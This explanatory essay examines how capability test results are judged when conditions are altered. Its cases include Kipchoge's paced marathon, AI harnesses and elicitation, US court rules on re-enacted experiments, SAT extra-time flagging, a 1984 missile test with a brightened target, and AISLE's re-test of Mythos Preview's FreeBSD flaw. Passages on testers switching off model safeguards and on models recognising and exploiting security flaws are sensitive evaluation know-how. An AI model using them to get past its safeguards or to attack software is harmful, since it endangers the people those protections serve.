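# Disputed Capability Tests: How Institutions Judge Altered Conditions and Decide What to Do

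## What test conditions are and why results are disputed

A capability test measures what a person, machine or program can do, as opposed to what it usually does. The result depends on both the subject and the test conditions, meaning the task, the time allowed, the help available and how the testers count a success. If the conditions change, the result may change too, and eventually someone objects that it no longer counts. AI laboratories, regulators, courts, armed forces and the organisers of benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compare their systems) all have to judge such objections. A case from athletics is a good introduction because the rules are published and nobody disputes the facts.

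### A marathon outside the rules

On 12 October 2019 in Vienna, the Kenyan runner Eliud Kipchoge became the first person to run a marathon (42.195 km) in under two hours, finishing in 1:59:40.2. INEOS, a British chemical company, organised and paid for the run, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. According to the IAAF (now World Athletics), the sport's governing body, 41 pacesetters worked in nine teams so that Kipchoge had fresh runners around him throughout. Five ran ahead of him in a V-shaped shield and two ran just behind. An electric car set a constant pace of 2:50 per kilometre and projected a green laser light for the pacesetters to follow. The organisers also chose the place and route for speed and kept several start dates and times open in case of bad weather, according to The Economist's *Eliud Kipchoge’s historic sub-two-hour marathon will carry an asterisk*.

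The IAAF did not recognise the time as a record because the run was not an open competition and pacemakers went in and out, The Standard reported. The German broadcaster DW gave another reason, that helpers passed Kipchoge his drinks from bicycles.

Written rules cover all of these. The IAAF's rulebook for 2018–2019 required a world record to come from a competition that the national federation had authorised and advertised in advance, with at least three genuine competitors, and Kipchoge had none. The same rulebook let runners take drinks only at official stations, with a warning for the first drink taken elsewhere and disqualification for the second, and forbade helpers to move alongside runners. World Athletics' *Technical Rules* (2020), which took effect three weeks after the run, forbid pacing by anyone not taking part in the same race and by almost any technical device. That clause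 allows a pacemaker who starts with the field, but he tires along with the other runners.

These lines are conventions, and the governing body changes them. The newer rules allow electronic lights that show progressive times during a race, which the older list of permitted aids did not include. In January 2020 World Athletics capped the thickness of most shoe soles at 40 mm and barred future models from competition until they had been on open sale for at least four months. The sale requirement makes sense because if only one runner can get a shoe, that runner's time reflects the shoe as well as the runner's ability.

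The official marathon record is now 1:59:30, down from 2:00:35. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran it at the London Marathon on 26 April 2026, and World Athletics announced on 23 July that it had passed the checks (*Ratified*, 2026). World Athletics describes Sawe as the first man to break two hours "in a record-eligible marathon". This wording allows for Kipchoge's earlier run, which was also under two hours but was not eligible for the record.

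### Three claims that a result may have to support

What the Vienna run proved depends on what someone wants to prove with it.

A comparison claim is the claim that one system does better than another under equal conditions. ("System" here means whatever is being tested, including a runner.) Record lists consist of comparison claims, and the Vienna time is useless for making them. In London, Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished second in 1:59:41, less than a second slower than Kipchoge in Vienna. But Kipchoge had a relay of fresh runners to shield him from the wind and Kejelcha did not, so the two times can't show which man ran better.

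A possibility claim is the claim that a system can do something under at least some conditions. The Vienna run is about the strongest evidence possible that a person can cover the marathon distance in under two hours, because Kipchoge did it. The help he had doesn't weaken that conclusion, but the claim should mention it. Kipchoge showed that a person can do it with rotating pacesetters to block the wind, a pace car and a course chosen for the attempt. It remained unclear whether anyone could do it in an ordinary race until Sawe did.

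A single success shows that something is possible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is impossible. Kipchoge had made a similar attempt at Monza in Italy in May 2017, also under engineered conditions, and finished in 2:00:25. He ran under two hours within the next thirty months, so the Monza result had not shown that the time was beyond human reach.

A prediction about use is a claim that a system will perform a certain way where people use it. For a marathon runner, the equivalent is an ordinary race. Kipchoge's best race time before Vienna was 2:01:39, and his best since is 2:01:09, in Berlin in 2022. A race organiser who used the Vienna time to forecast his next big-city marathon would have overestimated him by at least 89 seconds.

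So the same run is invalid as a comparison, valid as a proof of possibility and misleading as a forecast, even though nobody disputes what happened. Other results are useful for different purposes. Geoffrey Mutai ran 2:03:02 at the Boston Marathon in 2011, in a regular race against regular opponents. Men's Fitness' *Marathon world record* (2026) explains that this was only a course record because a world-record course may drop by no more than one metre per kilometre on average, about 42 metres in all, and Boston drops by about 140. The same rules limit the distance between start and finish so that a tailwind can't carry runners the whole way. Mutai's time therefore shouldn't be compared with times from flat courses, but it is an excellent guide to how fast a top runner can go at Boston.

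This is why the question "was the test valid?" has no answer until somebody adds "for what?"

### What can change in a test of an AI system

In AI, a capability test is usually called a capability evaluation. Its test conditions are everything about it other than the system being tested. Conditions are non-standard if they differ from the test's published rules or from the conditions under which people will use the system. Either can happen without the other. For example, a test that forbids internet access may follow its published rules exactly and still be non-standard for a program whose users will all be online.

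Seven kinds of condition come up again and again in disputes:

- Inputs, meaning the material the system has to work on. A developer tests a speech recogniser on studio recordings, though its users will be phoning from the street.
- Time. A program gets a full day for a task that people had to finish in an hour.
- Computing. A chess program runs on a thousand processors, and its rival runs on a laptop.
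- Tools. A model answers arithmetic questions with a calculator, and the earlier model it has supposedly overtaken had none.
- Human help. An engineer sees that the program is stuck and types in a hint.
- Safeguards. The testers switch off the filter that would normally block a dangerous answer.
- Scoring rules. A problem counts as solved if any one of ten attempts is right, where the published rule allows a single attempt.

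In practice, the conditions on this list overlap. More time usually means more computing, and a tool can add inputs, as when a search engine returns the answer key.

Understanding test conditions for a modern AI model requires four terms. The first is harness, the software around the model during a test. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The harness passes it the inputs, keeps its memory from one step to the next, gives it tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Changing the harness can greatly change the score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation scored one OpenAI model at 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and at 99.9% with another.

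Testers of an AI product also have to choose whether the harness is part of the system being tested. Athletics mostly avoids this difficulty, since everyone agrees that Kipchoge and the pace car are separate. If customers will get the model together with its memory and tools, there is a fair case for treating the whole package as the system under test. If the question is whether one model is better than another, the harness has to be equal for both. People who disagree over an AI score are often disagreeing about what the system includes, without noticing.

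Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a system can give. It includes rewording the instructions, giving worked examples, allowing many attempts, building a better harness and sometimes training the model further on similar tasks. Vienna was a large-scale effort of the same kind, applied to a runner. The lesson of Monza also applies. A poor score after a weak effort is weak evidence of what a system can do, so a tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to try hard to find it. But intense elicitation makes the result a worse guide to what an ordinary user will see, so no one setting suits every purpose.

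Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. They include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters that check its inputs and outputs. A test run with safeguards on measures the model and its protection together, while one run with them off measures what the model can do without that protection. Both results are useful, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the danger.

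A baseline is the result of another system, or of people, on the same test under the same conditions. A score of 80% means little without one, since it would be impressive on a test where specialists score 40% and poor on one where schoolchildren score 95%. A human score is not a baseline if the people had an hour and no reference books while the program had a day and a search engine.

### Three accusations

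People who challenge a test result tend to mix up three complaints: that the result was faked, that the testers hid an alteration, and that a known alteration makes the result irrelevant. Evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on the others.

Calling a result fake means claiming that the reported performance never took place, either because the numbers were invented or because a person did the work credited to a machine. Logs, recordings, witnesses and a repeat of the test can settle whether it did. The Vienna run, for example, had thousands of spectators and a live stream. A wrong number isn't necessarily fake. Sawe's live data from London included a 4:12 mile, which Men's Fitness reports was a timing error, and his record still stands.

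Hiding an alteration is a different offence, in which the performance was real but the conditions were not the ones the testers reported. Doping is the obvious example in sport. Under the IAAF's 2018–2019 rulebook, an athlete who broke a world record had to give a sample afterwards, even if nobody had accused them of doping, and the IAAF would not ratify the record without a test. The side that wanted the record therefore had to show that the conditions were clean.

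Proving that someone concealed something on one occasion does not settle whether they did so on others. Ruth Chepngetich's women's marathon record of 2:09:56, set in Chicago in 2024, still stands despite her 2025 doping ban because, according to Men's Fitness, she ran it before the date of her positive test. Even if one finds that rule too lenient, some such rule is needed whenever a tester loses credibility after publishing many results.

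A result can still be useful after a concealed alteration is discovered. Suppose a developer reports that its program solved a problem unaided, but it later emerges that an engineer supplied a hint. The original claim is false, and the developer loses much of its credibility. The result may still show that the program can solve the problem with a hint.

People who complain that a result is irrelevant accept that the performance was real and honestly reported. Of the three complaints, only this one fits Vienna, where the governing body itself published the number of pacesetters and the speed of the car. It is a good reason to keep the Vienna result off the record list, but not to reject it as evidence of what a human can do. More evidence of honesty can't settle the complaint, because whether it holds depends on the claim that the result has to support.

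Critics are wrong to call a result "rigged" when the published report describes every departure from the rules. They are disputing whether the result is relevant, but "rigged" implies fraud. Developers make the opposite mistake when they treat a footnote disclosing the extra help as enough to justify the headline comparison. The footnote shows that they didn't conceal the help, but the conditions were still unequal.

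### Who has to decide

Under the 2018–2019 athletics rulebook, a protest about a result went to the referee within 30 minutes of the official announcement, and an appeal went to a jury whose decision was final. Disputes over tests of machines and programs have no single procedure like this, and several kinds of institution may have to make different decisions about the same result.

Benchmark organisers decide whether a result is comparable enough with the others to belong in their ranking. If it isn't, they can put it on a separate list instead of rejecting it. World Athletics, for example, keeps one women's marathon record for races that include men and another, currently 2:15:41, for women-only races.

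Developers decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with which safeguards. When the worry is that a model could help someone do serious harm, the question is whether it can, so it is a weak objection that testers had to push hard to get the result. Developers also run many of the tests on their own products. Like INEOS in Vienna, they may choose the conditions, pay for the test and gain from a good result, so it always helps to know who ran, paid for and reported a test.

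Regulators decide whether a product may go on sale or stay in use. They usually have to predict what will happen in use, though for rare and severe dangers they may act on a mere possibility. Their decisions can affect people who already use a system, as in the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.

Courts decide whether a company misled its customers about a test, whether a party may use the result as evidence, or whether an agency that relied on the result acted lawfully. They seldom have to determine how capable the system is. A judge can find an advertisement deceptive, for example, without determining what the product can do.

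Predicting performance in use is hardest for military buyers, who must decide whether equipment that worked on a test range, with the maker's engineers standing by, will work for tired soldiers in bad weather against an enemy trying to make it fail.

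## How to tell whether an altered condition matters

Almost any test has something non-standard about it, so a critic who points to an alteration must also show that it changes what the result is evidence for. Asking five questions in order usually reveals whether it does. In an invented example, a developer announces that its AI model found a serious security flaw in a large program, and it later emerges that the testers had shown the model only the faulty passage of code.

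### Five questions in order

Whether an altered condition matters depends on what the developer claims. The claim may be that the model can recognise a flaw in a short passage, that it does so better than a rival, or that it will find flaws for a customer who hands over a whole program. Testing the model on a short passage doesn't undermine the first claim, or the second if the rival was given the same passage, but it does cast doubt on the third.

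The next step is to name the alteration precisely, because "the testers helped" is too vague to check. By choosing the passage, the testers removed the search through the rest of the program and also hinted that there was something to find. A critic who notices only the missing search might ask them to run the model on the whole program, and they could do so while still telling it that a flaw exists.

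The next question is whether the alteration made the test easier or harder. If it made the test easier, a success is weaker evidence that the system has the capability, and a failure is stronger evidence that it doesn't. If it made the test harder, the reverse is true. For example, if a speech recogniser passed its test in an unusually noisy room, the noise, if anything, strengthens the developer's case. Sometimes the effect is unclear until someone tests it, since a change such as longer instructions may help one model and distract another.

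It also matters whether the altered condition is present in actual use. If every user will have a certain kind of help, providing it in the test doesn't weaken a prediction about use. For example, a company might want a model to check each small change its programmers make, so testing it on short passages would be realistic. But most of those changes would be harmless, so hinting that a passage contains a problem would still be unrealistic.

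The last question is whether the result would survive without the alteration. The best way to find out is to rerun the test with only the contested condition changed. If the model still finds the flaw in the whole program with no hint, the critic was right that the test was altered, but the alteration didn't affect the result. If a rerun is impossible, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model, somebody has to estimate the alteration's effect. If several conditions changed, the testers should restore them together as well as one at a time. Two kinds of help may each be enough alone, and then the result will change only when both are removed.

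People like to jump straight to the rerun because it feels decisive. But a rerun for the wrong claim is a waste of money.

### How far a result should move an estimate

These questions give a direction but not a size. The likelihood ratio measures the size, and it is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio near 1 means the result is about equally probable either way, so it is hardly evidence.

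Bayes' rule, a standard theorem of probability, turns the ratio into a new estimate. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The case and its numbers are invented. The claim is that the model can find flaws in a large program unaided. Before the test, an assessor gives the claim a probability of 0.20 (the prior), so the odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. When shown only the faulty passage, the model passes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false, because many models that couldn't find the passage can still work out what is wrong with it. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds to about 0.30 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.23.

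Now the testers make the model search the whole program. It passes with probability 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false, so the ratio is 30. A pass raises the odds to 7.5 and the estimate to about 0.88.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the ability. When the models are given the passage alone, 190 of those 200 pass, and so do 640 of the other 800. That means 23% of the 830 models that pass have the ability. When they are given the whole program, 120 of the 200 pass and 16 of the other 800 do, so 88% of the models that pass have the ability.

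| What the model gets | Result | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty passage only | Pass | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Faulty passage only | Fail | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Whole program | Pass | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.88 |
| Whole program | Fail | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

A developer could still sensibly use the easier test to rule models out with little effort. Failing it cuts the estimate to about 0.06, lower than the 0.09 after a failure on the whole program, because a model that can't spot the flaw in a short passage is very unlikely to find it among thousands of lines. But it would be a mistake to report a pass as though the model had searched the whole program.

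An altered condition can raise scores without making the test worse, because the ratio can stay the same. Suppose a longer time limit raises the pass rate on the whole program from 0.60 to 0.90 for capable models and from 0.02 to 0.03 for the rest. Both rates rise by half, so the ratio is still 30 and a pass is as good evidence of capability as before. The longer limit would weaken that evidence if it raised the pass rate of the incapable models by a larger proportion than that of the capable ones.

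These probabilities are rarely known. Testers can estimate the 0.80 by giving the passage to models that have already failed on whole programs. The 0.60 is harder to estimate, because when an ability is new there may be no model known to have it. The 0.02, the chance of a false pass, affects the result most, and it depends on how well the testers closed off other ways to pass. If someone had described the flaw online before the model's training, an incapable model might repeat the description. If the chance of a false pass were 0.20 instead of 0.02, a pass on the whole program would raise the estimate only to 0.43.

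Priors are a matter of opinion as well. An assessor who started at 0.05 should be at 0.61 after a pass on the whole program, and one who started at 0.50 should be at 0.97. After a pass on the passage alone, they should be at 0.06 and 0.54, about as far apart as they began. Arguing about the ratio is usually more productive, because people with very different priors can agree on it.

A subtler error is to treat repeated successes as separate pieces of evidence. An incapable model that happens to be good with short passages will succeed on all ten isolated passages, so the ten results aren't separate evidence and their ratios shouldn't be multiplied. Multiplying them gives a ratio of about 5.6 and an estimate of 0.58, which are both too high.

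The second decimal place therefore deserves little trust. Even with no figures, an assessor can distinguish the two tests just by asking how often a system that lacks the ability would have passed.

### Experiments in American courts

Judges also assess altered tests, but without likelihood ratios. After a crash or an explosion, the parties often hire engineers to repeat the event outside the court, then show the jury what happened. US courts admit such an experiment as a recreation only if its conditions were substantially similar to those of the original event. This requirement does not apply if a party offers the experiment only to demonstrate a general scientific principle.

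*McKnight v. Johnson Controls, Inc* (Hansen, 1994) shows how this works. In 1988 a car battery made by Johnson Controls exploded and permanently blinded a 16-year-old, Randy McKnight, in one eye. Both sides agreed that a spark had ignited hydrogen escaping from the battery. They disagreed over whether the battery had left the factory with a defect or someone had damaged its vent caps later. McKnight's expert, Dr Jacobson, ran two tests on another battery of the same make and type. The appeals judge, Hansen, accepted one test and rejected the other.

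In the test that Hansen accepted, a laboratory measured the caps and the openings they were supposed to seal, and found gaps wide enough to let out significant amounts of gas. Johnson Controls objected that measurements vary between batteries and that the two batteries had come from different moulds. Hansen rejected this objection, partly because the company had conceded in its closing argument that the batteries were substantially similar.

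The other test looked for leaks directly. Jacobson drained the battery's fluid, pumped in helium at up to 5 pounds per square inch (psi) and plugged the holes in the vent caps for some of the measurements. At the time of the accident the battery was full of fluid, the pressure was zero and the holes were open. The company had evidence that the fluid helped to seal the battery, and the pressure made the casing bulge like a balloon. The alterations could therefore have caused the leaks that Jacobson detected, and Hansen ruled that the trial judge should have kept the test out.

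In an earlier case about an exploding tyre, the same federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, allowed a film of a tyre inflated to 20 psi more than the one in the accident. As Hansen explained, the tyre in the film was also smaller, which reduced the force of the explosion, and the trial judge had weighed one difference against the other. The plaintiffs admitted that their cameraman had taped over about six attempts needed to get the explosion. The missing footage hardly matters if the film is meant to show what such an explosion does to a person crouching nearby, but it would matter a great deal if the plaintiffs had wanted to show how easily the tyre explodes.

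Many differences in conditions don't keep a test out of evidence. In the First Circuit's *Robbins v. Whelan* (1981), a driver said that he had been going 40 to 48 miles per hour before an accident. The other side had a report that new cars of his model needed at most 169 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, and wanted the jury to infer that he had been going faster than he said. The appeals court held that the conditions were similar enough for the jury to hear about the report. Any remaining differences affected how much weight it deserved. If the driver's brakes were worn, for instance, his lawyer could say so and the jurors could discount the report.

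These decisions are consistent if similarity is a threshold. The party offering the test has to show that the test meets it, and the jury weighs any remaining differences. No court has said exactly where the threshold lies, but a difference seems most likely to exclude a test when somebody can explain how it alone might have produced the result. In *Cowens v. Siemens-Elema AB*, the Eighth Circuit upheld the exclusion of tests on wire screens because of the screens' manufacturing dates. Hansen noted that the defendant there had evidence that the dimensions had changed over the years, and that Johnson Controls had nothing comparable about its moulds. The court also considered people's behaviour in a later case about a ladder, upholding the exclusion of tests partly because the woman who had used the ladder had not deliberately thrown her weight backwards while jerking it.

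The rule is looser for experiments that only illustrate general principles, which gives lawyers a reason to describe their experiments that way. *Fusco v. General Motors Corp.* (Boudin, 1993) is the leading example. Carol Fusco's Chevrolet Chevette left the road in New Hampshire and hit a telephone pole. She blamed the crash on a steering part, the ball stud, which she said had broken from metal fatigue. General Motors said that hitting the pole had broken it. The company filmed a Chevette on its test track while a passenger deliberately disconnected the steering linkage. The wheel flopped over and dragged, apparently leaving a long black skid mark, and the car did not veer out of control. General Motors argued that the film only illustrated general principles.

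Boudin upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the film. In a passage that Hansen quotes, he wrote that the critical point was whether the film looked enough like the accident "to create the risk of misunderstanding by the jury", not how it was labelled. Hansen took this further and put experiments on a spectrum. The more closely an experiment simulates the accident, the more similar its conditions must be to those of the accident. McKnight's lawyers had also said that their tests only showed principles, but Hansen rejected this because the expert had used the same type of battery to explain what probably happened.

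Yet Hansen admitted Johnson Controls' own old tests on competitors' batteries, which had a different structure. McKnight's lawyer had offered them only to rebut the company's assertion that nobody else had thought of Jacobson's theory, and he told the jury that the batteries were different. Even large alterations can be acceptable when the evidence is used to support only a modest claim. The judge in *Veliz v. Crown Lift Trucks* similarly found the differences in a demonstration "essentially meaningless" because its purposes were so limited.

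The rule leaves room for disagreement because similarity is a judgement. Any two events differ in many ways, and which differences matter depends on what caused the accident, which is usually what the trial is about. Appeals courts also leave most of the decision to the trial judge and step in only for a clear error, so two judges could rule opposite ways on the same experiment and an appeals court could let both rulings stand.

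Excluding an altered test can also discard information. The film of the Chevette had some bearing on whether a broken ball stud leaves a heavy skid mark, and a General Motors expert told the jury that the break would have left one. The judge excluded the film, which would have supported the expert's testimony, so that jurors wouldn't mistake a staged drive for the crash. A laboratory or regulator with its own engineers needs less protection and can usually keep an altered test but give it less weight. Someone watching a polished video of an AI system is in a position closer to a juror's.

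Hansen found that the trial judge had been wrong to admit the leak test but left the $1.2 million verdict in place, because the measurements alone supported the expert's theory. McKnight's lawyer had also mentioned the leak test only twice in his closing argument, both times briefly.

### Extra time in examinations

A judge can consider experiments one at a time, but an examination board needs a standing policy for thousands of people, some of whom can't show what they know under the usual conditions. Specialists in educational testing therefore distinguish accommodations, which alter the conditions but not the skill being measured, from modifications, which change the skill that the test measures.

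Large print in a mathematics exam is an accommodation, since the exam isn't a test of eyesight. Reading the questions aloud is also an accommodation in mathematics, but it is a modification in a test of reading, so classifying a change requires knowing what the test is for. Legal documents can use these terms differently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2012) explains that the federal regulation on examinations uses "modifications" for changes that most people call testing accommodations.

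Extra time is the hard case because it inflates the score if speed is part of the skill being tested. The College Board, which owns the SAT, a US college admissions test, maintained that the SAT was not meant to measure speed. If so, extra time for a student with dyslexia removes an obstacle unrelated to the skill.

One way to check whether extra time matters is to give it to students with and without the disability and compare their gains. If extra time removes an obstacle, students with the disability should gain much more. If both groups gain equally, the time limit was lowering everyone's scores and extra time is just an advantage. A strict version of the check requires that students without the disability gain nothing.

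Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li reviewed the research in 2005 and found that extra time tended to raise scores for students with and without disabilities, with larger gains for those with disabilities. On that evidence, extra time fails the strict check but passes the looser one. It seems to be partly an accommodation and partly an advantage, which makes it hard to classify under a policy that has to choose one label.

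Two College Board studies of the SAT weakly support the same conclusion. This account of them relies on *Disabling the SAT*, an opinion piece in Education Next by a critic of the board. In the first, Brent Bridgeman of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops and runs the test, and his colleagues gave randomly chosen students without disabilities about 50% more time per question by removing some questions from an unscored section. They estimated that extra time on the whole exam would raise such students' scores by at most 10 points in the verbal part and 20 in mathematics. Students who scored below 400 in mathematics gained nothing, and the strongest students gained most.

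The other study followed students who took the SAT normally and then again with extra time because of a disability. They gained 45 points in verbal and 38 in mathematics, while students without disabilities who took the test twice in normal time gained 13 and 12. Subtracting the ordinary gain from a second attempt leaves about 32 and 26 points for the extra time, which is well above 10 in verbal but not far above 20 in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the students with disabilities had asked for extra time after a first attempt, so they were not a random sample, and because Bridgeman's students did not know beforehand that they would have extra time and could not plan for it. Neither study gave extra time to both groups under the same conditions, which the check requires.

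College grades provide another check, because admissions officers use the SAT to predict them. If extra time inflates scores, students who had it should get lower grades than their scores predict. According to Education Next, this was true overall but not for women, who made up about 40% of those who got extra time. Defenders of extra time pointed out that the SAT overpredicts the grades of Black men by about the same amount, yet nobody put a warning on their scores. Education Next replied that those men had taken the standard test, so their results could not show that a test given under different conditions was equivalent to it.

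### The fight over marked scores

For decades ETS handled the doubt by marking the scores, a practice known in the field as flagging. Education Week (2001) describes an asterisk for "nonstandard testing conditions", with a note that the score might not accurately reflect the person's ability.

Mark Breimhorst, who has no hands, took the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, with extra time and a computer with a trackball. The schools he applied to rejected him, and in July 1999 he sued Educational Testing Service (ETS), Education Week (2002) reported. In March 2000, Judge William Orrick dismissed one claim and let the others go ahead, including one under the Americans with Disabilities Act, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Breimhorst v. Educational Testing Service*. ETS settled without a trial and stopped flagging disabled students' scores on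 the GMAT and several other tests, but the SAT was not among them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Agrees to Stop Flagging Disabled Students’ Test Scores* (2001).

For the SAT, the College Board and Breimhorst's lawyers agreed to appoint an expert panel, which voted 4–2 to end the marks. The College Board dropped them starting in October 2003. In *Breimhorst v. ETS*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Disability Rights Advocates, say the panel found that the marks were discriminatory and had no psychometric justification. The U.S. Department of Justice later wrote that the majority had found the two kinds of score equivalent.

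The evidence was weaker than this suggests. Education Next reports that the panel's two measurement specialists both had to say whether scores with and without extra time were comparable. Robert Brennan said they were not and voted to keep the marks. Sireci, three years before his review, said he was not sure and voted to end them.

The two sides then disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The professional standards for testing allowed a score to go unmarked when there was "credible evidence" that it was comparable with ordinary scores. Without such evidence, the testing company was supposed to tell readers what had changed, if the law permitted. Sireci complained that the standards never defined credible evidence. The article objected that the majority had reversed the burden by wanting proof that the scores were *not* comparable. With studies as inconclusive as these, whichever side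 carries the burden will lose. An AI developer who says "nobody has shown that our harness made a difference" reverses the burden in the same way.

The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, kept marking extended-time scores for another decade. It noted on score reports that a person had received extra time and left those scores out of its percentile rankings, as Judge Edward Chen explained in a ruling quoted by Courthouse News. A California agency sued, and the federal government took the agency's side. In 2014 the council accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law School Admission Council Agrees to Systemic Reforms and $7.73 Million Payment*, the council would stop marking extended-time scores and pay $7.73 million in penalties and in compensation for more than 6,000 people.

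The council admitted no liability, according to the ABA Journal's *LSAC to pay $7.73M, change LSAT policies in settlement of ADA suit*. In a statement quoted by Inside Higher Ed, it insisted that professional testing standards supported marking the scores. Since both cases ended in settlements, neither produced a judgment on whether the scores were comparable. An earlier challenge to marked scores, *Doe v. National Board of Medical Examiners* (1999), had failed for lack of evidence.

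The better arguments against the marks concerned the test takers. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that a mark reveals a disability without the person's consent, and that fear of this may stop people from asking for the time they need. These concerns don't apply to software, because a note that a model had twice the usual time or a special harness reveals nobody's medical history. The old professional standard therefore suits AI scores well. It requires printing the alteration beside the score unless there is credible evidence that the alteration makes no difference.

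Education Next also published a proposal to let every student choose between ordinary time and extra time with a mark on their score, so that the mark would no longer identify anyone as disabled. Benchmark organisers can do better, because they can test the same model under both conditions and publish both scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its two harnesses.

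## Changed inputs

Testers can greatly change a result by giving the system easier or harder material, without altering the system itself. The US Army once made a target easier for a missile to detect, and investigators who examined the test ten years later had to distinguish that change from a plan to fake the result.

### A missile test with a brighter target

On 10 June 1984 the US Army launched a dummy warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. An interceptor launched from Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, destroyed it in space by crashing into it. This was the fourth and last flight of the Homing Overlay Experiment, and the interceptor had missed on the first three. The Army wanted to know whether an interceptor with an infrared (heat) sensor could find, track and steer into a target that resembled a Soviet warhead.

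In August 1993 The New York Times, citing four unnamed former officials, reported that the successful flight was a fraud. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, an opinion piece from that September, repeats the central allegation that the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor a receiver. If so, the interceptor had followed a signal, and the test did not show that its infrared sensor worked. Frank Gaffney, a former defence official, replied that the interceptor had no receiver. Other officials said the beacons were weak transmitters for range safety.

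The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, examined the affair at the request of Senator David Pryor. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception programme had existed, but it differed from the one newspapers had reported. The Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defences. According to European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994), the target carried explosives that would blow it up even if the interceptor flew past. The plan covered the first two flights, but the interceptor missed by too much for an explosion to look like a hit, and the department dropped the plan before the third.

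GAO examined each suspicion about the fourth flight. The test data were consistent with a collision, and the collision destroyed the target, not an explosive charge. Records showed that the interceptor had steered by its own infrared sensor and not by a beacon. Some hardware from the deception programme remained on the target, but GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor. Because the programme could only have disguised a miss, it could not have faked the result of a flight in which the interceptor hit the target.

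GAO also found that the department had increased the target's infrared visibility, which the newspapers had not alleged. The department did this because it wasn't sure how well the sensor would work, and it did not tell Congress. The secrecy also misled the Christian Science Monitor's columnist, who defended the test partly by saying that the fourth flight used "virtually the same setup" as the three misses, but European Stars and Stripes reports that project officials had taken steps to improve the odds for that flight.

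The possibility claim still holds. An interceptor of 1984 could find a target by its heat and hit it, at least if the testers had made the target stand out. The prediction about use is much weaker, because the Soviet Union would not have brightened its warheads. GAO judged the enhancement reasonable given the doubts about the sensor, but that doesn't establish that a real warhead would have been as easy to see. The Army had no more flights in the experiment on which to try a dimmer target. The test couldn't support a comparison claim, because there was no rival interceptor.

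Pryor was not satisfied and told The New York Times that he still saw the enhancement as part of a pattern of deception. He was conflating two things, since the explosives would have faked a hit and the brighter target helped to produce a real one, but his objection to the concealment had merit. GAO concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the experiment's performance, which is fair if "performance" means whether the interceptor hit. But members of Congress were deciding whether to pay for a defence against real warheads, so the target's brightness mattered to them almost as much as the hit.

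### Mythos Preview and the single function

In a dispute over AI and software security in April 2026, critics made the inputs easier. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected organisations. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Its main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, that let an outsider take complete control of any machine running a common file-sharing service. Anthropic said that Mythos had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" this flaw. Anthropic ran the tests and reported the results itself.

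That sentence describes three abilities. Discovery means finding a flaw in a large program without being told where to look. Recognition means seeing what is wrong with a piece of code that someone has already picked out. Exploitation means turning the flaw into a working attack. A system might be excellent at one of these and poor at another, and most of the argument that followed was about which of them was hard.

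AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws, tested whether cheap models could do the same work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes how the company extracted the faulty function (a named block of code that does one job) from FreeBSD. AISLE told eight models what the function was for and that one of the values it handled came from the network, then asked them to assess its security. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text).

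The models are unlikely to have memorized the answer. Two of the eight were open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, months before anyone published the flaw.

The models recognised the flaw, but AISLE had done the discovery for them. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own from start to finish. He argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search anyway, so the model inside it need not be expensive. That may be right, but it depends on the rest of the system, which this experiment left out.

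The experiment is still useful as a baseline for one step, recognising the flaw. If eight cheap models can explain the flaw once they are given the function, whatever made Mythos special must lie elsewhere, in the search, the checking or the attack.

The eight-out-of-eight result was for the easier flaw, in FreeBSD. AISLE ran the same test on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another free operating system, that takes delicate reasoning about arithmetic. Only one of the eight models solved the whole problem, and a second solved part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the OpenBSD code as robust.

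AISLE gave the models more help with exploitation, and the evidence there is weaker. It told them which of FreeBSD's usual protections were missing and asked whether an attacker could use the flaw, and they reasoned about this competently. It then described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome in building its attack. None of the models came up with Mythos's solution. Several proposed others that Fort found plausible, but AISLE did not run any of them, so the test does not show whether they would work. Fort suggested that Mythos's main advantage was in this kind of engineering, but guessed that the gap would narrow if the smaller models had tools.

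### The same function after the repair

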